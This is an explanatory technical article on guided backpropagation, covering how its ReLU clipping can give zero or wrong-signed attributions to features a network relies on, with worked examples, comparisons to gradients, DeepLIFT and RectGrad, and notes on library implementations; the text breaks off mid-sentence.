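# Why guided backpropagation can give zero or negative scores to features a network relies on

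## What the sign of an attribution means

Guided backpropagation is a method for explaining a neural network's output. It takes one input, such as a photograph, and one output number, such as the network's score for "dog", and gives each input feature (here, each pixel) a number called an attribution, which is meant to show how much the feature mattered and in which direction. Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues proposed the method in 2014 for networks built from a simple component, the ReLU.

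Researchers usually display attributions as a heatmap over the input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes a convention in which red marks features that push the output up and blue marks features that suppress it. Guided backpropagation can get the sign wrong, or return zero for a feature on which the output depends. Recognising either error requires knowing the correct sign, which is less obvious than the two colours imply.

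### The score, the gradient and the backward pass

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write a network of m layers as

f(x) = Wᵐ φ(Wᵐ⁻¹ φ(… φ(W¹x + b¹) …) + bᵐ⁻¹) + bᵐ,

where the W are the weights, the b are the biases and φ is the nonlinear function. In a ReLU network φ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A unit is active when its ReLU receives a positive number, and off otherwise.

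A classifier computes one number per class, called the class's score. A softmax then usually turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the score because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall, and they wanted to study one class only. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field by Sarpong and Commey (2026), follows the same convention.

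The gradient is the rate at which the score changes when a feature increases slightly. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, the gradient for each feature is its weight. Close to any given input, a deep network behaves almost like a weighted sum, and the gradient gives the weights of that local approximation.

Backpropagation computes the gradient by carrying a signal from the score back to the input. At each connection, it multiplies the signal by the weight. At each ReLU, it leaves the signal unchanged if the unit was active in the forward pass and sets it to zero if the unit was off, regardless of whether the signal is positive or negative. Equivalently, Ancona and colleagues describe the gradient as a sum over all paths from the feature to the score, where each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if it passes through an inactive unit.

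A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to see this:

y = −3·ReLU(2 − x) + ReLU(5 − x).

At x = 1 the hidden units have the values 1 and 4, both are active, and the score is −3 + 4 = 1. The path through the first unit has weights −1 and −3, whose product is +3, and the path through the second has weights −1 and 1, whose product is −1. The gradient is the sum of these products, +2, so a small increase in x raises the score. The connection with weight −3 is inhibitory, meaning that a more active first unit lowers the score. Its path still makes the gradient positive, because increasing x makes that unit less active. At x = 3 the first unit is off, so only the second path contributes and the gradient is −1.

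### Reliance, gradient and contribution

"This feature matters to the prediction" can mean that the network relies on the feature, so changing it would change the output. It can also mean that increasing the feature would raise the score, which is a statement about the gradient, or that the feature's present value adds to the score, which is a statement about its contribution. These three meanings are not equivalent, even in the simplest model.

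Consider a linear model that computes a frost score y = w·x, where x is the temperature relative to the seasonal average and w = −2. On a cold day with x = −1, the score is +2. The gradient is −2, since a slightly warmer day would have a lower frost score. The contribution is weight times value, (−2)·(−1) = +2, and the score would fall to zero if the temperature returned to average. Both signs are correct, so the cold supports the prediction of frost even though the gradient for temperature is negative. In a linear model, the gradient and the contribution have the same sign when the feature's value is positive and opposite signs when it is negative.

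Attributions can disagree in size as well as in sign. Ancona and colleagues imagine a model of future capital, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second. The gradient is almost ten times larger for the second investment, which is the right comparison for someone deciding where to put the next dollar. But the first investment contributes $105,000 of the resulting $115,000. They call the gradient a "local" attribution and the contribution a "global" one. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) uses the same two words the other way round, so it is safer to check the formula than to rely on the label.

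*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the distinction with a network that detects cars. The gradient shows what would make an image more or less a car, whereas someone looking at a heatmap more likely wants to know what makes it a car. The paper also shows that for ReLU networks without biases, the sum over all features of gradient times value equals the score. With biases, the two differ. In the two-unit network at x = 1, the product is 2·1 = 2 but the score is 1, and the missing −1 is what the biases alone produce when x = 0.

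A feature's contribution is always measured against a reference value that stands for the feature's absence, and zero is only the usual choice. In the same network, the score is −1 at x = 0, 3 at x = 2 and 0 at x = 5, so the value x = 1 contributes +2 measured from 0, +1 measured from 5 and −2 measured from 2. Sarpong and Commey give a two-feature example, f = x₁·x₂ at the point (1, 1), using integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the input and multiplies it by the distance. The method splits the credit evenly when the reference is (0, 0) and gives all of it to x₂ when the reference is (1, 0). They regard both answers as valid, each for its own comparison.

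Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, prove a related result, that the sign of an averaged gradient can change with how far from the input the average reaches, so a negative sign need not reflect a negative contribution. In the two-unit network, for example, the gradient is +2 between x = 1 and x = 2, and −1 from 2 onward. For an input at x = 1, the average gradient is +2 up to x = 2, zero up to x = 4, and −1/4 up to a reference at x = 5.

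A network can also rely on a feature whose gradient is zero. At x = 6 both hidden units are off, the score is 0 and small changes in x don't affect it, but moving x back to 1 would raise the score to 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduces a requirement for such cases, called Sensitivity(a): if an input and a reference differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient fails this requirement where the function is flat.

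### How the encoding enters

The sign of a feature's gradient depends on how the feature is coded as a number. If 1 stands for "immune" and 0 for "at risk", a model that predicts infection will have a negative gradient on that feature. Swapping the two codes and adjusting the weights so that every prediction stays the same makes the gradient positive.

Contributions depend on a different choice, which input value counts as zero. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of image networks in geoscience, tested this with synthetic pictures of square and circular frames. The network had to decide which shape covered more area. Frame pixels had the value 1 and background pixels the value 0. The experimenters then subtracted 1 from every pixel and corrected the first layer's biases, which left the network's predictions and gradients unchanged.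 But gradient times input and most variants of layer-wise relevance propagation now gave zero to the body of every frame, even though the frames still determined the answer, because these methods multiply by the pixel value, which was now 0.

*Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Baldassarre and Azizpour, 2019) addresses a similar concern by coding binary features as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1. This makes it easier for relevance to reach the input, because a feature value meaning "not sick" can receive its own contribution when coded as −1, whereas a 0 would block it. If two networks compute the same function under the two codings, the gradient with −1 and +1 is half the gradient with 0 and 1 and has the same sign.

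### How the choice of score enters

The sign of an attribution also depends on the score it explains. Baldassarre and Azizpour trained a network to predict who catches a disease from whom, with a positive score meaning "infected", so evidence for "healthy" lowers the score. For a person who is immune and stays healthy, the gradient on the "immune" feature is therefore negative, as it should be. A reader who takes blue (negative) to mean "evidence against the prediction" will misread it, because the prediction was "healthy" and immunity was the best evidence for it.

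The literature has no single sign convention. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) uses two. For several classes, it takes the gradient of the probability that the input does *not* belong to its predicted class, so a positive entry means that increasing the feature weakens the prediction. For two classes, it takes the gradient of the probability of the positive class, and recommends flipping the sign to see what would favour the negative class.

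They also show that the sign for a feature can differ between examples even when the score is fixed. In a classification of iris flowers, they put two species, setosa and virginica, in one class and versicolor in the other. Setosa has smaller petals than versicolor, and virginica has larger ones. Larger petals therefore make a setosa less typical of the shared class and a virginica more typical of it.

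In the geoscience study's example with real images, a network correctly assigned a climate map to the class "two or more atmospheric rivers" (long bands of moist air). When the experimenters explained the low probability of "no atmospheric rivers" instead of the predicted class, the methods that gave readable attribution maps showed roughly the same patterns with the opposite sign.

With a softmax, a feature can raise the score of a class and still lower its probability, or the reverse. Suppose that a network gives "dog" and "wolf" a score of 0 each, and so a probability of 50% each, when an animal's ears are hidden. Visible pointed ears add 1 to the dog score and 2 to the wolf score. The dog score rises, but the probability of "dog" drops to 27%. *ECSEL* (2026) derives the general rule that a feature raises the probability of a class only if its effect on that class's score exceeds the average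 of its effects on all the scores, weighted by the current probabilities.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, call the ears in such a case a weak positive contributor, and prove that the true attribution of such a feature is positive for the score and negative for the probability. In one of their examples, a handwritten 7, the pixels with negative attributions form a 1 and lie on the digit that the network recognised. The proof concerns the network's own behaviour and holds for any explanation method, so blue patches on the recognised object don't by themselves show that the method has failed. This difference in sign can't occur when the output is a single score passed through a sigmoid, the usual arrangement for yes-or-no questions, because the probability then rises exactly when the score does.

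### Omission and sign reversal

A negative attribution on a feature that supports the prediction can therefore be correct. Two kinds of error are possible. In an omission, a feature the network relies on receives an attribution of zero. In a sign reversal, a feature that raises the network's score receives a negative attribution, or one that lowers it receives a positive attribution. Identifying a sign reversal requires first defining "raises". In the frost example, −2 is correct for a method that reports the effect of increasing the feature, but it is a sign reversal for a method that reports the feature's contribution.

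Baldassarre and Azizpour compare three methods that compute different quantities. Sensitivity analysis (SA) uses the gradient as the attribution, usually after squaring it. Guided backpropagation (GBP) propagates the gradient backward but also sets negative signals to zero at each ReLU. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score itself among the units of each layer in turn, down to the input.

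For SA without the squaring, and for LRP, it is fairly clear what a sign should mean. It is less clear for GBP, because GBP alters the gradient. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* also lists it among the techniques that do not decompose the score, so its numbers are not contributions either. The natural comparison is with the unaltered gradient, although people who look at GBP heatmaps may well read them as contributions. In the case of an immune person among sick neighbours, both SA and LRP identify the immunity, but GBP misses it because the gradient there would be negative. This is an omission whether GBP's scores are compared with gradients or read as contributions, since the network relies on the feature and both its gradient and its contribution are nonzero.

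Evidence against the class being explained occurs in ordinary inputs as well as toy problems, and a signed method can detect it. When Ancona and colleagues removed pixels from images of handwritten digits, starting with those that had the most negative attributions, the score of the target class went up. But on Inception V3, a large image classifier, all the gradient-based methods they tested, which did not include guided backpropagation, predicted the sign of a feature's effect poorly.

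## How guided backpropagation changes the backward pass

Guided backpropagation began as a way to visualize what a unit in an image network responds to. It combines two earlier methods, which differ only in how they carry a signal back through a ReLU.

### The two earlier methods

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, looked for the input pattern that had caused a given activation in a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters over an image. They attached a "deconvolutional network" that runs the same operations in reverse. To examine one unit, they set every other activation in its layer to zero and sent the result back toward the pixels.

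The procedure has three steps at each layer. The first reverses max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. To make this possible, Zeiler and Fergus recorded the positions of the largest values, which they called switches, during the forward pass. The second step sets negative values to zero, and the third applies the layer's filters in transposed form.

Their reason for the second step was that ReLUs make every feature map (the grid of one filter's outputs) non-negative in the forward pass, so a valid reconstruction of a feature map should be non-negative too. This argument is about what values a hidden layer can take, not about which units raise or lower the activation under study.

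According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016), Simonyan and colleagues published a paper a month after the deconvolutional network appeared, using the plain gradient instead. They also compared the two procedures operation by operation. The two are identical at convolutions, and at max-pooling the switches send the signal to the same place as the gradient does. Only the ReLU step differs. The gradient blocks a signal if the unit was off in the forward pass, whereas the deconvolutional network blocks it if the signal itself is negative.

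### Combining the two masks

In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained an image classifier without max-pooling. Some of its filters moved two positions at a time, which shrinks the image as pooling would. Without pooling there are no switches, so the deconvolutional network could run without an input image. This gave recognisable patterns for the lowest layers but no sharp structure for the higher ones. They explained that a unit in a high layer responds to many patterns, so no single picture can represent it, and a useful reconstruction has to depend on a particular image.

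The gradient's mask makes the backward pass depend on the image because it records which units the image switched on. Springenberg and colleagues kept both masks, blocking a signal whenever the unit's forward input or the signal itself was negative. They called the method "guided" because the signal from the higher layers adds guidance to ordinary backpropagation. They said they blocked negative signals because these correspond to neurons that decrease the activation of the unit they wanted to visualize. They noted that the result is not a true gradient "but rather an imputed version".

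"Striving for Simplicity: The All Convolutional Net" compared guided backpropagation with the deconvolutional network by replacing the larger steps in a trained network with max-pooling, which provided switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while the deconvolutional network failed completely without them. Because adding pooling after training might have put the deconvolutional network at a disadvantage, the paper repeated the comparison on a network trained with pooling, and guided backpropagation again gave the cleaner pictures. Both comparisons judged the pictures by eye and did not measure whether changing the highlighted pixels would change the unit's activation.

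Blocking negative signals suits the method's original purpose, which was to picture what excites a unit. Such a picture can reasonably leave out whatever inhibits the unit, but an account of what a prediction depends on must include it. It was easy to apply the method to predictions as well, because a class score is also the activation of a unit, and the original paper already included pictures for the layer just before the softmax. By 2019, Baldassarre and Azizpour were using it to explain predictions, and they described the clipping as concentrating the explanation on features with an excitatory effect on the output.

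*Salient deconvolutional networks* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) presented the same combination under the name DeSaliNet, one of eight reversed networks that differed in how the signal passes back through ReLU and pooling layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi wrote that only the plain gradient had an immediate interpretation, because it is the derivative of the network. But the backward ReLU strongly affected the pictures, and object edges did not appear without it. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, later attributed the sharpness of such pictures to partial recovery of the input image.

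### The three rules on one vector

Let z be the number a ReLU received in the forward pass, and let s be the backward signal that arrives at its output. The three methods pass the following signal on to the ReLU's input:

- Gradient: s if z > 0, otherwise 0.
- Deconvolutional network: s if s > 0, otherwise 0.
- Guided backpropagation: s if z > 0 and s > 0, otherwise 0.

Four units are enough to cover every combination of signs.

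| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input z | 2 | −1 | 3 | −4 |
| Incoming signal s | 0.5 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Gradient passes | 0.5 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Deconvolutional network passes | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient and guided backpropagation differ only at unit 3, which was active and received a negative signal. A small increase in that unit's activation would lower the score, so its gradient is −3. Guided backpropagation replaces the −3 with zero, the same value it gives to units 2 and 4, which were off. From this point on, the backward pass does not distinguish an active unit that lowers the score from a unit that had no effect.

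The deconvolutional network makes a different error at unit 2. It passes a signal of 2 through the unit, although the unit was off and a small change in its input would not have affected the score.

### The rule for a whole layer

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, write guided backpropagation for a whole layer as

r_l = W_lᵀ [M_l r_(l+1)]⁺.

The formula reads from right to left, in the order of the backward pass:

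- r_(l+1) is the list of backward signals at the outputs of layer l, with one entry per unit.
- M_l is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that was active in the forward pass and a 0 for each unit that was off. Multiplying by it applies the gradient's mask.
- [ ]⁺ replaces every negative entry with zero, which is the clipping step.
- W_l is the matrix of weights that layer l uses in the forward pass. Its transpose, W_lᵀ, uses the same weights to carry the signals from the units back to the layer's inputs.
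- r_l is the resulting list of signals at the inputs of layer l, which are the outputs of the layer below.

Removing the clipping step from the formula gives the gradient, and removing M_l instead gives the deconvolutional network's backward pass. The biases do not appear as separate terms, but they affect the result because they help determine which units are active.

Within each layer, the backward pass clips the signals before multiplying them by the weights. The multiplication can produce new negative signals, which the ReLU of the next layer down clips. There is no ReLU below the first layer, so its signals r₁, which are the attributions of the input features, can be negative.

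Suppose the four units in the table form the first layer and receive two input features, A and B. A's weights to the four units are 2, 1, 0 and 1, and B's are −4, 0, 1 and 2. Only unit 1 still carries a signal after clipping, so guided backpropagation gives A a score of 2·0.5 = 1 and B a score of −4·0.5 = −2. The gradient also includes unit 3's signal of −3, so it is 1 for A and −2 + 1·(−3) = −5 for B. Both values for B are negative, but in other cases the missing term can change a score's sign or make the score zero.

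Zeiler and Fergus's procedure also filters after removing negative values, so its pictures can contain negative pixels. This is consistent with their reasoning about valid reconstructions, because they subtracted the average image from each input before training. That made negative pixel values normal, whereas a feature map has no negative values after a ReLU.

Sixt and colleagues point out that the clipping also means the backward pass is no longer a linear function of the signal. With the gradient, explaining the negative of a score reverses every sign, so the gradients in the example would change from 1 and −5 to −1 and 5. Under guided backpropagation, the incoming signals would become −0.5, −2, 3 and 1, so unit 3 would now pass its signal and unit 1 would not. The attributions would change from 1 and −2 to 0 and 3. Explaining "not infected" instead of "infected" can therefore change more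 than the signs of the attributions.

### What the software does

The source code of Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch networks, shows that the last step has no clipping. Before the backward pass, the code attaches a function called a hook to each ReLU layer. During the pass, after PyTorch applies the gradient's mask at a ReLU, the hook sets the remaining negative signals to zero. Once the code has computed the gradient of the chosen output with respect to the input, it removes the hooks and returns the result with its signs unchanged. For the deconvolutional network, the same hook uses the signal from before the mask.

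Captum finds a ReLU by its type, and only if the programmer has made it a separate layer of the model. PyTorch also allows a ReLU as a plain function call, which the hooks do not affect. The documentation includes a warning about this, but the code raises no error. If every ReLU in a network is a function call, Captum's guided backpropagation returns the ordinary gradient, and if only some are, it returns a mixture of the two.

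Other libraries find the ReLUs differently. MONAI, a medical imaging library, temporarily replaces layers that it identifies by the name "relu", so an activation stored under an unrelated name would keep its ordinary gradient. TorchRay, a library from Facebook, does cover function calls, as a usage example from Facebook shows. In Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.guided_backprop*, the documented formula requires a forward input greater than zero, but the code blocks only inputs below zero. A unit whose input is exactly zero therefore passes a positive signal in TorchRay but blocks it in MONAI.

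The explanation also depends on whether the output being explained is a class's probability or its score before the softmax. Captum's usage example explains the probability. Guided backpropagation doesn't clip signals at the softmax, but the softmax changes the signals that reach the last hidden layer. A hidden unit can raise the class's score and still lower its probability, as the pointed ears do in the dog-and-wolf example. Guided backpropagation then removes the unit from the explanation of the probability but keeps it in the explanation of the score.

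### Removing signs at the input

Many published heatmaps contain no negative values because of a further step after the backward pass. For example, the supplementary materials for *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes* describe taking the absolute value of the plain gradient in each colour channel and keeping the largest of the three for each pixel. Its settings for guided backpropagation are the same apart from the ReLU rule, so a pixel with channel scores of 0.2, −0.9 and 0.1 receives 0.9.

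Taking absolute values changes the attributions of A and B in the example from 1 and −2 to 1 and 2. B correctly keeps the larger magnitude, but a reader can no longer tell that the two features had opposite signs. Setting negative values to zero for display instead gives 1 and 0, which makes B appear irrelevant even though guided backpropagation gave it a nonzero score. Drawing the positive and negative parts as two separate maps would avoid both problems.

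Two functions in the same library can differ in whether they return signed values. MONAI's basic version of guided backpropagation does. Its smoothed version adds random noise to the image 25 times by default, squares the results, combines them and takes the square root, so no value can be negative unless the user changes a setting. Captum's guided backpropagation keeps its signs, while its plain gradient method, called "Saliency", returns absolute values by default. Someone who compares these two Captum methods with default settings will see negative values only for guided backpropagation, and could wrongly attribute them to the clipping.

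### Activations other than ReLU

Guided backpropagation has no standard definition for activation functions other than ReLU. The documentation for TorchRay's deconvolutional network warns that networks with other non-linearities may need further modifications, and the same difficulty applies to guided backpropagation. A ReLU responds to small changes only when its input is positive. A leaky ReLU also responds when its input is negative, because it multiplies negative inputs by a small number instead of setting them to zero. For a unit with a negative input, one could block the signal because the input was negative, or let a positive signal through because the unit still has an effect.

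Smooth activations raise a second question, whether to clip the signal before or after multiplying it by the activation's slope. The order doesn't matter if the slope is never negative. But GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, has a slightly negative slope for some negative inputs. At an input of −1, its slope is about −0.083. A signal of +1 then becomes −0.083 if it is clipped before the multiplication and 0 if it is clipped after. A signal of −1 becomes 0 if it is clipped before and +0.083 if it is clipped after.

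In practice, which activation layers guided backpropagation modifies depends on the software. Captum attaches its hooks only to ReLU layers, so in a network that uses GELU throughout, its guided backpropagation is just the gradient. Olympus, another library that implements the method for PyTorch models, lets the user choose the type of activation layer and defaults to ReLU. Springenberg and colleagues used leaky ReLUs in one of their networks, but made their pictures from other networks.

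### RectGrad, a stricter relative

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, proposed a method called Rectified Gradient, or RectGrad, that removes more of the signal. They suspected that gradient heatmaps look noisy because networks let irrelevant features through their ReLUs. At each hidden unit, RectGrad multiplies the unit's activation a by the incoming signal s, and passes the signal on only if the product exceeds a threshold τ:

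pass s if a·s > τ, otherwise 0.

With τ = 0, this is the guided rule, because a ReLU's activation is never negative and the product is positive only when both a and s are. A higher threshold also blocks units with small positive products. In the four-unit example, the activations are 2, 0, 3 and 0, so the products are 1, 0, −9 and 0. A threshold of at least 0 but below 1 keeps only unit 1, and a threshold of 1 or more blocks all four units. To keep the signal from dying out, Kim and colleagues set τ for each layer at a chosen percentile q of that layer's products.

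RectGrad is stricter than guided backpropagation only if the threshold is above zero. In the example, q = 0 would set the threshold at −9, the lowest product, and the rule would pass the signals of units 2 and 4, which were both off. This probably helps explain why Kim and colleagues found the heatmaps incomprehensible at q = 0. Between about q = 20 and q = 80, the heatmaps barely changed and resembled guided backpropagation multiplied by the input. They thought this was probably because most activations are zero, which keeps the threshold near zero. They used q = 98 for their main comparisons.

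Kim and colleagues justified multiplying activation by gradient with a small linear model, f = a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄ + b, where a₁ to a₄ are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The four products are 3, 20, −100 and 0. Choosing the largest activation would select a₁, and choosing the largest gradient would select a₄, which contributes nothing because its value is 0. Choosing the largest absolute product would select a₃, which they also rejected because it lowers the output and a classifier picks the class with the highest score. Their rule selects a₂, which has the largest positive product.

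So RectGrad deliberately discards the largest influence in this model because of its sign. The RectGrad paper also states that the thresholding works with any activation function, so RectGrad is defined for activations where guided backpropagation is not. But the equivalence at τ = 0 fails for activations that can be negative, such as GELU, because the product of a negative activation and a negative signal is positive, so the negative signal can pass.

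At the input, RectGrad multiplies each feature's signal by the feature's value and sets negative results to zero. If A and B both have the value 1 and τ = 0, their final scores are 1 and 0. Unlike guided backpropagation, this form of RectGrad cannot give negative scores, so a feature that counts against the prediction can score no lower than zero.

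## How a supporting feature ends up with a zero or negative score

Guided backpropagation sets the signal at an active hidden unit to zero when it is negative. A negative signal means that making the unit more active would lower the network's output. A feature can raise the output by making such a unit less active, but guided backpropagation removes this effect. The feature then gets a score of zero if it has no other path to the output, or a negative score if its other paths lower the output, even when it raises the output overall.

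### One path and four combinations of signs

The smallest case has one input x, one hidden unit h and a score y:

h = ReLU(w·x + 2) and y = v·h,

where w and v are each +1 or −1. At x = 1 the hidden unit has the value 3 or 1, so it is active in every case. The signal that reaches it is v. The gradient is this signal times w. Guided backpropagation (GBP) first replaces v by zero if it is negative, and then multiplies by w.

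| First weight w | Second weight v | Effect of increasing x | Gradient | GBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | raises h, which raises y | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | lowers h, which lowers y | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | raises h, which lowers y | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | lowers h, which raises y | +1 | 0 |

The two methods differ only where v is −1. When w is +1 and v is −1, the feature lowers the score and GBP omits it. The immunity feature in the infection network fits this pattern because it has a negative gradient and a GBP score of zero.

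When both weights are −1, the feature supports the score, but guided backpropagation still omits it. For example, an image classifier might have a hidden unit that responds to bare ground and lowers the score for "ski slope". Snow raises the score by making this unit less active, but guided backpropagation gives the snow zero on this path.

The table shows that GBP reports a negative influence if the inhibitory connection is in the first layer, and loses a positive influence if both connections are inhibitory. But descriptions of the method tend to mention only the loss of negative influence. Wang and colleagues call GBP's inability to identify negative influence a clear drawback. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, write that it can fail to highlight inputs that contribute negatively.

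Some users of the method regard the second omission as a benefit. Joshi and Guerzhoy (2017), in *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network to tell which way up a photograph is, and used a variant of guided backpropagation to find the cues it used. They did not want to highlight pixels that act by turning a feature off, because such pixels are evidence that something is absent from the image. Any image lacks many features and contains only a few, so they thought it made less sense to count evidence of absence.

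This choice is reasonable for a picture of visible cues such as light fixtures and birds. But the argument for it is about the hidden feature, while what it omits is part of the input. In the ski slope example, bare ground is absent, but the pixels that lose their score show snow, which is present and which the network relies on.

GBP returns zero for a larger share of weight-sign combinations on longer paths. On a single path with several hidden units, all of them active, it returns a nonzero score only if every weight after the first is positive. A path with four weights has 16 possible combinations of signs, and GBP returns zero for 14 of them, including seven where the gradient is positive. Two negative weights in a row cancel each other in the gradient, but GBP clips the signal to zero after the one nearer the score, before the other can make it positive again.

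On a single path, GBP returns either the gradient or zero, so it can give a feature a score of zero but cannot reverse the score's sign. The sign can reverse only when there are at least two paths.

### A published example with a flat region

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the omission with a network that has two inputs and one hidden unit:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂).

With both inputs at zero, the hidden unit has the value 1 and the score is 0. As the inputs grow, the hidden unit's value falls and the score rises. Once i₁ + i₂ reaches 1, the network is saturated, meaning that the hidden unit stays at 0 and the score stays at 1 however large the inputs become.

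| i₁ | i₂ | Hidden unit | y | Gradient for each input | GBP for each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When both inputs are 0.25, each supports the score through two negative weights. Setting either input to zero lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.25. The gradient is correct, so clipping alone causes guided backpropagation to give both inputs a score of zero.

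When both inputs are 1, the gradient is also zero because the hidden unit is off. GBP shares this mask with the gradient, so the mask would block the signal even without clipping. Resetting one input to zero does not change the score, because the other alone keeps the hidden unit off. The network's reliance on them shows only when both are reset, which lowers the score to 0.

Shrikumar and colleagues proposed DeepLIFT for such cases. It compares each unit's value with its value at a reference input instead of measuring the effect of small changes. If the reference sets both inputs to zero, DeepLIFT's rule for ReLUs gives each input 0.5 at the saturated point, and these contributions add up to the change in the score.

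Removing the clipping would fix the scores at 0.25, but fixing the scores at 1 requires a method that uses information from beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the input. The literature sometimes conflates the two problems. The main text of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* explains GBP's failure of Sensitivity(a) by the fact that it passes signals only through ReLUs that are on, which is a defect the gradient shares.

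The paper's appendix has an example in which clipping is responsible:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)).

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, f is 1 and the gradient for x₂ is −1. Lowering x₂ to 0 raises f to 2. But the signal that arrives at the unit ReLU(x₂) is never positive, so GBP gives x₂ a score of zero at every input. Here the feature that scores zero lowers the output, whereas in the network of Shrikumar and colleagues the inputs that score zero raise it.

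### From zero to the wrong sign

The network from the opening section has two hidden units, and the one input feeds both:

y = −3·ReLU(2 − x) + ReLU(5 − x).

At x = 1, both units are active and the score is 1. The table below shows each step of the backward pass, with and without clipping.

| | ReLU(2 − x) | ReLU(5 − x) | Total for x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at x = 1 | 1 | 4 | |
| Signal from y | −3 | +1 | |
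| Weight from x | −1 | −1 | |
| Term in the gradient | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Signal after clipping | 0 | +1 | |
| Term in GBP | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Clipping removes the +3 and keeps the −1, so guided backpropagation returns −1 where the gradient is +2.

Running the network forward shows that the GBP score for x has the wrong sign. Setting x to 0 lowers the network's score from 1 to −1, and increasing x to 1.5 raises it to −1.5 + 3.5 = 2. So x supports the score, both under a small change and when its contribution is measured from zero. The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, which keeps the negative signal, also gives x a score of +2.

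The strength of the inhibition makes no difference to GBP. Replace the 3 in the formula by any positive number a, and the gradient at x = 1 becomes a − 1, while GBP stays at −1:

- At a = 0.5 the gradient is −0.5, and GBP has the correct sign but twice the size.
- At a = 1 the gradient is zero, because the two effects cancel, and GBP reports an effect that a small change in x does not have.
- At a = 300 the gradient is +299, and GBP is still −1.

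In this network, the more strongly x supports the score, the further GBP is from the gradient.

The opposite error needs only a change in the first layer. In the network

y = −3·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 4)

the score is −3 + 5 = 2 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 0, so x lowers the score. The gradient is −3 + 1 = −2. Clipping removes the −3 and leaves +1, so a feature that counts against the prediction appears to support it.

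For any network with one hidden layer, it is possible to say exactly when the sign will be wrong. Let vᵢ be the weight from hidden unit i to the score, and let wᵢ be the weight from the feature to unit i. Summing over the active units,

gradient = Σ vᵢ·wᵢ and GBP = Σ max(vᵢ, 0)·wᵢ.

The difference between them is the removed part, R, which is the sum of vᵢ·wᵢ over the active units with a negative vᵢ. GBP is the gradient minus R. If the gradient is nonzero, there are four possibilities:

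- If R is zero, GBP equals the gradient.
- If R has the opposite sign to the gradient, GBP has the correct sign but is too large.
- If R has the same sign as the gradient and is smaller, GBP has the correct sign but is too small.
- If R has the same sign and is at least as large, GBP is zero when the two are equal and has the wrong sign when R is larger.

In the example network, R is +3 and the gradient is +2, so the feature's score is negative even though its gradient is positive. In the unsaturated region of y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), R and the gradient are both +1, so the score is zero. Exact zeros are most likely when a feature affects the output only through units with a negative signal, because otherwise the surviving terms would have to cancel each other.

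### What the first layer permits

Nie and colleagues derived a general form for the result of guided backpropagation, first for a network with one convolutional hidden layer and then for deeper ones. Apart from a positive scaling factor for display, it is

GBP = Σ cᵢ·wᵢ, with every cᵢ ≥ 0.

The sum runs over the active units of the first hidden layer. Here wᵢ is the list of weights from the input features to unit i, and cᵢ is the signal at unit i after clipping. In a convolutional network, each position of a filter on the image counts as a separate unit. The gradient has the same form, except that its coefficients can be negative.

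The formula holds at any depth because the last clipping step takes place at the first hidden layer. The layers above only determine how much of each first-layer weight vector is added, and that amount is never negative.

As a result, a feature with only negative weights to the active first-layer units cannot get a positive GBP score for any output of the network, and a feature with only positive weights to them cannot get a negative one. In the example network both first-layer weights are −1, so no choice of second-layer weights could give x a positive score. If a classifier computed ten classes from the same two hidden units, GBP would give x a zero or negative score for all ten, including any that depend on x being large.

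A feature with both positive and negative first-layer weights can get a positive or negative attribution. Even then, the attribution's sign may not match the feature's effect on the network's output score, because the coefficients leave out every unit through which the layers above lower that score.

### Explaining y and explaining −y

If a yes-or-no classifier outputs a single score y, a method finds the evidence for "no" by explaining −y. A consistent signed method should give each feature opposite scores for y and −y.

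For the example network,

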